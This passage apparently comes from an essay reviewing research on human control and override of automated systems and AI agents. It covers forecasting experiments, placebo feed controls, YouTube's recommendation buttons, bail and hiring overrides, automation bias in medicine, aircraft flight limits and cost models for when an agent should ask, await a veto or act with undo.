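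Participants then chose a method for ten more estimates. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. Having had some control may have made people trust the model more. Another possible reason is that people in the second group had not made any estimates of their own, so they had not yet seen how inaccurate their estimates would be.

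A tight limit on users' changes seems a good compromise for designers, since people accept the algorithm and do little to make its results worse. But if people are just as willing to use a system when they can change almost nothing as when they can change more, their willingness is poor evidence that they have much control over it.

The effect also extends to human forecasts. In a related experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People do not always avoid algorithms, however. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that people rely on it widely in search engines and shopping services. Earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues also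 found that most people chose an algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Being able to adjust a system may therefore matter most after people learn that it makes mistakes.

These results may not carry over to AI agents. A forecaster sees each number and can change it before it counts, and a bad change reduces only her own bonus. The surveyor's assistant either sends an email or doesn't, so she can't adjust that action by a few percent. Overruling half of the model's estimates is closer to how she uses her assistant, but she would first have to find out which of its actions to overrule. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test professional forecasters, and they caution that people may be less willing to use a much less accurate algorithm.

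### Control over the process or the outcome

The participants in those experiments could change the model's answers, which is called outcome control. With process control, people influence how a system reaches its answers. The surveyor has outcome control if she can rewrite the assistant's email, and process control if she can choose which project files the assistant uses to write it.

Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compared process control with outcome control in 2023. They mostly replicated the earlier result for outcome control. Process control worked less consistently. People were more willing to use a model if they had chosen the type of algorithm behind it, but not if they had chosen what information it used. Giving people both kinds of control was no better than giving them one.

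The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* gives a little more support to process control. It cites studies in which forecasters who could select and configure a model were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts. They did not always pick the best model, but they often avoided the worst. The surveyor might likewise make fewer corrections to emails if she had chosen how her assistant writes them, though nobody in these studies used an agent.

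People might also want control because they cannot see how a model works, so *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested whether showing them the model's reasoning could be enough. Being able to adjust the predictions again made people more willing to use them, but seeing the reasoning made no clear difference. Explaining why the assistant chose Tuesday may therefore be a poor substitute for letting the surveyor change the day.

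### When a result is easy to correct

Quentin Roy and colleagues studied what happens when automation is inaccurate but its results are easy to correct in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (2019). They recruited 750 people online to play a game that could be partly automated. Participants operated a simulated crane and had to choose between using the automation again and continuing by hand, according to the textbook chapter *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*. The researchers varied the automation's accuracy and its "controllability", meaning how easily and how far people could modify its results by hand.

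In the crane task, when controllability was high, people remained equally satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. This supports designs that make an AI system's work easy to edit. However, participants strongly preferred to work by hand whether controllability was high or low, even though working by hand was much slower. Control kept people satisfied but did not make them more willing to delegate, whereas in the forecasting experiments it increased both satisfaction and use. One possible reason is that people may enjoy moving a crane, while few enjoy guessing test scores.

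Steady satisfaction in the experiment means only that low accuracy bothered people less when they could fix the result. It does not show that they would choose a controllable system over an accurate one. A crane's mistake is also visible at once, but if the surveyor's assistant misreads a measurement, even an excellent editing tool will not help her until she notices the error.

### Controls that do nothing

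In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using a social media feed were more satisfied when they had settings for it, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity but could instead shuffle them at random. When a feed did not match people's expectations, they often took responsibility for the mismatch.

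A later experiment, also co-authored by Vaccaro, found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 762 American adults who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some had one that only shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. In the original experiment, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In this one, the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points.

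One reason may be that only about 30% of people with a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. Hsu and colleagues think this was because these people expected the slider to improve the feed. They tested other explanations, such as people enjoying a click that changes something, and found little support for them. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, who were more like the original participants, also found only small effects.

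The original fake slider may also have been useful. People in that study saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them something new to read. People in the later study could scroll through a long feed without touching the slider. If this explains the difference, part of the original effect came from a real benefit rather than from an illusion of control.

Hsu and colleagues' results also bear on whether people value a veto they never use. In the follow-up experiments, people who left the slider alone felt more in control than people who had no slider, but were no more satisfied. This increase in perceived control did not appear in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that people may take "I felt in control" to mean either that they could have changed the feed or that they had successfully changed it. The surveyor could truthfully agree with the statement in the first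 sense whenever she lets a booking go ahead.

False controls can also encourage people to take more risks. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people who had finer control over their personal information chose to share more of it. They also describe Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which restricted who could see a user's data but still let her friends' apps receive it. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Similarly, the surveyor might let an agent reorganise her only copy of a client's records because she wrongly believed its undo button worked.

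### What YouTube's buttons change

YouTube lets people reject its recommendations, for example by clicking "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, tested these controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, which activated one of YouTube's own controls in the background. The researchers randomly assigned people to different controls and counted how often YouTube then recommended videos similar to the ones they had rejected.

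According to Mozilla's summary, even the most effective control prevented fewer than half of these unwanted recommendations. One volunteer removed from their watch history a video about the medical effects of eating cookie dough. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had eaten or drunk something harmful.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a spokesperson said they apply to a particular video or channel and do not block a whole topic. YouTube may have designed them that way, but a user who thinks she has rejected the topic has still misunderstood what her click will do.

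Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got better results from some of the same buttons. They used programs that behaved like YouTube users. Each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers also asked 300 American adults who used YouTube whether they knew the buttons existed.

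| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage, simulated users | People who knew of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for a watched video, 30% for a recommended one | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

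The two studies disagree most about "Not interested". Timing is unlikely to explain this, because the volunteers' data came from December 2021 to June 2022, as infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022) reports, and Liu and colleagues ran their test that August. It is more likely that the results differ because people and programs behaved differently. The programs rejected videos repeatedly and watched nothing else, whereas a volunteer might reject one video and then watch another like it. The studies also measured different things, since one compared pairs of videos and the other measured a topic's share of the homepage.

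Persistent clicking can therefore work, but few people are likely to click as persistently as a program. Also, none of the actions significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations shown beside a video while it played.

YouTube has since added a feature that lets people type what they want to watch, so they can ask for videos in advance instead of objecting to them afterwards. Dataconomy's *YouTube tests a custom feed* (2025) describes the feature, and heise online's *YouTube* reports its initial release to logged-in users in the United States. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* explains that the custom feed is separate and the standard homepage remains. YouTube warns that videos watched in the custom feed enter the user's ordinary watch history and may affect her homepage too. The new feature is therefore not evidence that the old buttons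 work any better.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, points out that it is less clear how to remove unwanted content on a platform that learns mainly from what people watch than on one that learns from who they follow.

### Offering a control, using it and having an effect

A control can fail to help users because few of them use it or because it has little effect. In Liu and colleagues' survey, about 56% of people knew about the "Not interested" button, and 83% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. If people who did not know about the button were just as likely to receive such recommendations, fewer than half of everyone who received them had ever used the button. The best-known button, "Dislike", was among the least effective in both studies.

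Each stage needs a different test. Looking at the screen shows whether an agent offers a stop button. To learn whether people use it, someone has to watch them work, preferably on a task where the agent sometimes goes wrong. Only trying to stop the agent during an action shows whether it stops, as the OpenClaw user discovered.

Satisfaction ratings cannot replace any of these tests. People in the forecasting experiments chose the model more often when they were offered the chance to make adjustments, before they had made any. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, satisfaction rose slightly among people who used the slider, even when it did nothing. A low rating is also hard to interpret, because people may dislike a button that works perfectly if they have to press it forty times.

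Ratings of recommendation controls are an especially weak guide to how people would rate controls on agents. An unwanted video usually wastes a few seconds before the user scrolls past it. If the surveyor's veto over her assistant fails, a client may receive another client's survey. The surveyor would probably care much more whether her control works, but she might have less chance to find out because she could use the assistant for months before needing to stop it.

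### Are people happier with choices they can reverse?

Even a control that works may reduce satisfaction. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert studied photography students who had to decide which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their minds afterwards. The students did not expect this to affect how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less. In a further study, most participants still wanted the option to change their minds.

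Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people normally come to like what they have chosen, and that being able to change their minds interferes with this. A student who must keep a print has good reason to find things to like about it. If she can still exchange it, she may keep comparing it with the one she gave up. Similarly, the surveyor might keep switching between two arrangements of her report long after either would have been good enough.

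This can be reconciled with the forecasting experiments, where people who could make changes were more satisfied. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the forecasting method, while Gilbert and Ebert asked how much people liked what they had chosen. Someone can be glad to have an undo button and still like her report less because she keeps wondering whether to press it.

The photography result applies best to choices between good options that depend on taste. It is a weak reason to remove undo from an AI agent, because people mostly need to reverse an agent's actions when something has gone wrong. If the assistant has deleted the section on damp, the surveyor needs to restore it, because the report is incomplete however satisfied they are with it.

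## Do people's overrides improve results, and when should a system not allow them?

The surveyor improves her report by restoring the section on damp, but people also overrule systems that were right. An override helps only if the person's decision turns out better than the system's, so judging someone's overrides requires counting the correct decisions they spoil as well as the errors they correct.

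### Counting corrections and mistakes

Suppose an AI tool diagnoses damp in 100 houses from photographs and meter readings. For each house it suggests a cause, such as a leak, condensation or groundwater rising through the walls. A surveyor accepts 80 of the suggestions and overrides 20. Builders later open up the walls and find the true cause in every house.

| What the surveyor does | Houses | Correct if she had accepted everything | Correct after her decision |
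|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct recommendation | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Accepts a wrong recommendation | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces a wrong recommendation with the true cause | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong cause | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Replaces a wrong recommendation with another wrong cause | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 83 |

Eight of her 20 overrides correct an error and five spoil a correct diagnosis. Although fewer than half are right, together they leave three more houses with the correct diagnosis. This count treats all errors as equally serious, though. If each spoiled diagnosis led to a needless new floor and each correction only saved a tin of paint, her overrides would do more harm than good.

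### When only one outcome is visible

Builders can check every diagnosis, but a court can check a bail decision only when the judge releases the defendant. The court then learns whether he comes back for trial and whether the police arrest him again. If the judge detains him against an algorithm's recommendation, nobody finds out what he would have done if released.

Comparing judges' results directly is also misleading. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see less misconduct than a lenient one, even if she is no better at predicting it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, deal with both problems by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

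1. They take the share of defendants the judge releases, say 80%.
2. They find the risk score below which the algorithm would also release 80%.
3. They estimate how many of the people below that score would commit misconduct if the court released them all.
4. They subtract this estimated rate from the misconduct rate among the people the judge actually released. A positive result means that her overrides made decisions less accurate.

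The third step requires outcomes for people the judge detained. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their results show roughly what happens when that whole group goes free. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extend the trend across judges to a 100% release rate.

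They applied this method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

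The comparison is fair only if the judges' goal is the one the algorithm was built for. In this city the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for missed court dates and for new arrests. In a setting such as sentencing, where decision-makers may properly weigh other things, the same gap could reflect different values rather than worse predictions.

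### Hiring against a test

Employers have a similar problem, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. A manager made an "exception" by hiring, for example, a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired.

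The researchers studied 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after the test began. They measured how long new employees stayed, because the typical worker left after 99 days and the firms had to pay for training. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6–7% sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location and controlled for the mix of applicants.

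Managers passed over some applicants and then hired them in a later month. Green applicants in this position stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and the latter difference was uncertain. In firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers in exchange.

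The study's main weakness is that its data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception even though the manager followed the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, which still allows for some exceptions having been good ones.

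### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A risk tool scores each case from 1 to 20. If the tool marks a case for mandatory investigation, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool incorrect information, and some of the scores were wrong.

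De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to find out whether screeners noticed the wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 referrals and recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' later decisions supported these choices. Of the investigated cases in this range, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

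The screeners could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, so they had accurate information that the tool lacked. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, though they could not test either explanation. They also point out that many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

This result is compatible with the bail study. The bail algorithm was working normally, and judges mostly failed to predict misconduct better than it did, whereas the screeners' tool had the wrong facts. People may be better at noticing that a system has the wrong facts than at making better predictions from the right ones. For an AI agent, this supports letting the surveyor check a delivery date against the client's message more than relying on her hunch that one courier will be late.

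### Doctors and automation bias

Doctors override their prescribing software when they dismiss one of its warnings, for example that two drugs interact. They dismiss many of these alerts, but the number alone does not show whether they are careless. A doctor may dismiss an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But a doctor who sees dozens of irrelevant alerts may start dismissing all of them, including important ones. Judging these overrides requires examining each patient's case and working out what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert.

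Evidence is mixed on whether doctors improve care by departing from written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which Abaluck and colleagues found that differences in how well treatment worked for different patients did not justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

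The opposite error is automation bias, in which people accept wrong advice because it came from a machine. It can cause errors of omission, as when the surveyor overlooks a leak because the tool did not flag one. It can also cause errors of commission, as when she has a sound floor torn up because the tool recommended it, even though her own readings were normal.

Wrong advice can have a large effect on experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

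It is less clear that such errors happen *because* a machine gave the advice. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be a more general tendency to follow advice.

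### Studies with current AI systems

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI assistant that answers medical questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether its citations supported it. They could then change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

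The published counts also imply that CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors would have done even better by accepting all of them. They kept the right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong, but finished with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right. By the method in the damp example, they lost a net 36 correct answers by departing from its advice.

Whether the doctors resisted wrong advice depended heavily on the citations. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to say that its citations supported it. Still, a citation that only appears to support an answer is evidently a poor safeguard.

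Another study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested how pathologists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it only 67 times. These switches corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

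Training doctors to use AI does not necessarily protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that gave one group of doctors some erroneous AI advice and the other only sound advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports what appear to be the trial's results. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the first group, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and 84.9% in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the AI. Both groups had AI, so the gap shows only the harm from bad advice compared with good advice, although the newsletter treats it as harm from using AI.

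### Are people and AI better together than apart?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision.

The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

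The average conceals a large difference between two situations. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people judged hotel reviews and identified birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
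| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no sound basis for overruling a tool that does this well. If so, overrides that improve results today could worsen them as the AI gets better, even if the person's skill stays the same.

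The type of task also matters. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing, they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (*g* = 0.19). This is some reason to expect the surveyor's edits to a report to help more than her overrides of a diagnosis. The review only covers experiments from before mid-2023 and leaves out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone.

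More recent medical studies fit the pattern reasonably well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Reviews published in 2026 found that doctors using AI did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the studies differed widely and had a substantial risk of bias.

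### What distinguishes people who override well?

The best bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendant. Their advantage seems to have come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, and less weight to demographic factors such as race.

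The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

Experience is a less reliable guide. Very experienced radiologists were better than beginners at resisting wrong suggestions but still followed many of them. Good and bad bail judges had similar years of experience, although the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

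Some people follow advice for reasons other than trusting it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may find the release easier to defend when the algorithm had recommended it.

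More public scrutiny does not seem to solve this problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If the surveyor has to fill in a form to reject a diagnosis but can accept it with one click, the designer should expect her to accept more wrong diagnoses.

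### When should a system refuse an override?

Even when most people's overrides worsen results, there can be good reasons to allow them. The bail study implies that full automation would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also remove the judges who do better than the algorithm. If Allegheny County had let its tool decide alone, wrong scores would have determined which families the county investigated. Preventing rare failures like this can justify keeping an override that slightly worsens ordinary decisions.

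These studies also concern questions whose answers don't depend on what the decision-maker wants, while much of what an AI agent does depends on what its user wants. If the surveyor wants the courier on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, she is deciding what her assistant should do, not making a worse prediction than it did. Evidence that people predict badly is therefore no reason to take away her veto over her own bookings.

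A stronger reason to withhold an override is that there is no time to use one. Shneiderman's framework generally favours high human control, but he makes exceptions for airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. A defibrillator, for example, has to work when its owner is unconscious and can't approve the shock. Weapons are the most troubling exception, because a system that acts too fast for human control can still hit the wrong target. The same paper cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, as an example of a disaster caused by excessive autonomy.

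A system may also block an override to protect other people. Shneiderman's examples include train systems that prevent drivers from going too fast on curves. The passengers have not agreed to let the driver take that risk. Similarly, the surveyor's firm could block her assistant from sending one client's survey to another, even if she tells it to, because her authority over her own work does not extend to someone else's confidential information.

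People may also want a system to enforce limits they set for themselves, like the user who asked an AI model not to let her order sweets on impulse. A £30 spending limit will not help the surveyor much if she can remove it instantly when a deadline is close. But her circumstances may change, so a limit that takes a day to lift is easier to defend than one she can never lift.

In these cases, the system either blocks an action or continues one that a person is trying to stop. Blocking an email leaves things as they were, and someone can usually send it later. Continuing an action against a person's wishes is much riskier because every second may add to the damage, so a reason that justifies blocking may not justify continuing. But blocking can also be dangerous in an emergency, such as when a car won't start and its driver needs to escape a fire.

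### Airbus and Boeing limits

Airbus and Boeing limit what pilots can do in different ways. On modern Airbus aircraft, a computer interprets the pilot's stick movements. In normal operation, it will not bank the plane beyond about 67 degrees or pull up sharply enough to overload the structure, however hard the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's computer-controlled aircraft, such as the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go beyond it.

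With the Airbus approach, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer find the steepest climb that will not stall the plane. Boeing's approach helps in an emergency that designers did not foresee, when damaging the aircraft is better than hitting something. It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is better, because the two companies' aircraft, crews and routes differ in many other ways.

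Airbus limits also depend on accurate sensor readings, so a protection that overrules the pilot can itself create danger when the readings are wrong. In 2008, false readings caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. Sensor faults can also remove a protection. When the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over, the computer turned off its protection against stalling.

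### What the 737 MAX pilots could switch off

MCAS, an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It did not limit what the pilot's controls could do. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* recounts that in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

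The pilots had two main ways to counter the MCAS software, and the article oversimplifies when it says that they did not know how to override it. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back electrically, but MCAS could start again a few seconds later. Two cut-out switches between the seats disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, which stopped MCAS completely. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

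The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly used the switches on the control wheel but not the cut-out switches. They had no reason to know that MCAS existed. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had used the cut-out switches and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing directed pilots to the cut-out procedure.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the cut-out switches. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor that could have moved the stabiliser back from where MCAS had put it. The plane was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

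The cut-out switches therefore let the pilots override the software but gave them no practical way to undo what it had already done. To save the plane, they had to recognise the problem amid several misleading warnings, stop the software early enough, and then reverse its changes. A stop button on an AI agent can fail in the same way if it leaves a change half-finished and also disables the tool needed to restore the original.

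### What a locked system needs

If nobody can override a system in time, its designers have to prevent the errors a person would otherwise catch. Shneiderman says fully automatic devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. MCAS fell well short of this standard, since one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. It also limited MCAS so that pilots could always counter it by pulling back on the controls.

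Testing cannot cover every situation, so someone other than the immediate user should usually be able to intervene. Lift passengers cannot override the doors or the safety brakes, but Shneiderman notes that firefighters have their own override controls. The surveyor's firm could similarly let a data protection officer release a blocked email after checking the recipient and the attachment. The officer must be reachable and have the authority to release it, or the surveyor will be unable to get a mistaken block lifted.

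Nobody can intervene in the few milliseconds an airbag takes to inflate. People can still monitor failures across thousands of cars and recall a faulty model. A recall protects later drivers, but anyone who crashes before then has to rely entirely on the quality of the design.

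## When should an AI agent ask first, wait for a veto, or act and offer an undo?

Most of what the surveyor's assistant does leaves time for her to step in, so its designer can choose among three policies. The assistant can ask and wait for her approval, announce an action and carry it out unless she vetoes it, or act at once and let her undo the result. The best policy depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how well she checks its work.

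### When is a guess good enough to act on?

In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes debated whether people should delegate to software at all. Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that designers could combine automation with direct manipulation if the software weighed the costs of a wrong guess. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

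Leave out asking for the moment. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *W* the cost of wrongly acting when she does not want it, and *M* the cost of wrongly doing nothing when she does. (Horvitz scores all four outcomes from 0 to 1. Each of these costs is the gap between the right response and the wrong one.)

1. If the software acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*.
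2. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*.
3. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If wrongly acting does 1 unit of harm and wrongly doing nothing does 0.5, an assistant should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If an undo button cuts the harm of wrongly acting to 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. An assistant that is 40% sure the surveyor wants her draft renamed should therefore rename it only if she has the undo button.

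The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that it rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

If the assistant can also ask, there are two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a question costs 0.1 whatever the answer, and the answer is always right. With the original costs, the assistant should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9. With the undo, it should ask only when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5. If a question cost 0.15, the assistant with an undo should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing would always have a lower expected cost.

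The formula needs a realistic *p*. LookOut learned its estimates from about 1,000 emails sorted by whether they called for scheduling, and its worst mistake was showing an unwanted calendar. An agent that can book, pay and send has many more ways to misread a request. If it overestimates its own accuracy, it will act when it should have asked.

### What the policies cost

Horvitz's threshold applies to a single guess. To compare policies, a designer needs to know how much of the user's time each one takes over many actions. As an illustration, suppose 2% of the assistant's actions are mistakes, and the surveyor loses 300 minutes to each mistake that isn't undone. Answering a question takes her half a minute, and undoing a mistake takes five minutes.

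| Policy | Calculation (minutes) | Average cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with no control | 0.02 × 300 | 6.0 |
| Ask first; she catches 70% of mistakes | 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.3 × 300 | 2.3 |
| Ask first; she catches 10% | 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 | 5.9 |
| Act and offer an undo that works for 90% of mistakes | 0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300) | 0.69 |
| Act and offer an undo, but the action cannot be undone | 0.02 × 300 | 6.0 |

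Undo takes little of the surveyor's time because she deals only with the mistakes, whereas approval requires her to answer a question about every action. With these figures, undo is better than careful approval if it works for more than about 63% of mistakes. Approval is better than no control at all only if she catches more than about 8% of mistakes.

The size of the possible loss matters too. If the user catches 70% of mistakes, a half-minute question is worth asking only when a mistake would waste more than about 36 minutes. If she catches only 10%, that threshold rises to 250 minutes.

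### The courier and the email

Acting and offering an undo suits the courier booking because she has hours to cancel, even if cancelling technically compensates for the booking rather than reversing it. But a mistake counts towards the 90% that undo fixes only if she sees the notice before the van arrives, so the assistant should send it promptly and put the date at the top.

Some email mistakes are easier to fix than others. If the assistant gives the client the wrong delivery date, the surveyor might spend five minutes correcting it. At an error rate of 2%, these corrections would take her six seconds per email on average, a fifth of the time a question takes her. But a correction is little help if the assistant has attached another client's survey, so it could ask first about any email with an attachment.

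Delayed sending is a middle option. The assistant finishes the email, tells the surveyor, and waits ten minutes before sending it. Some email programs call a similar feature "undo send", but it is a veto window because the email has not yet been sent. This is level 6 on the 1978 scale of automation. It also applies, on a small scale, Zhai and colleagues' suggestion to arrange an agent's work so that the irreversible steps come later.

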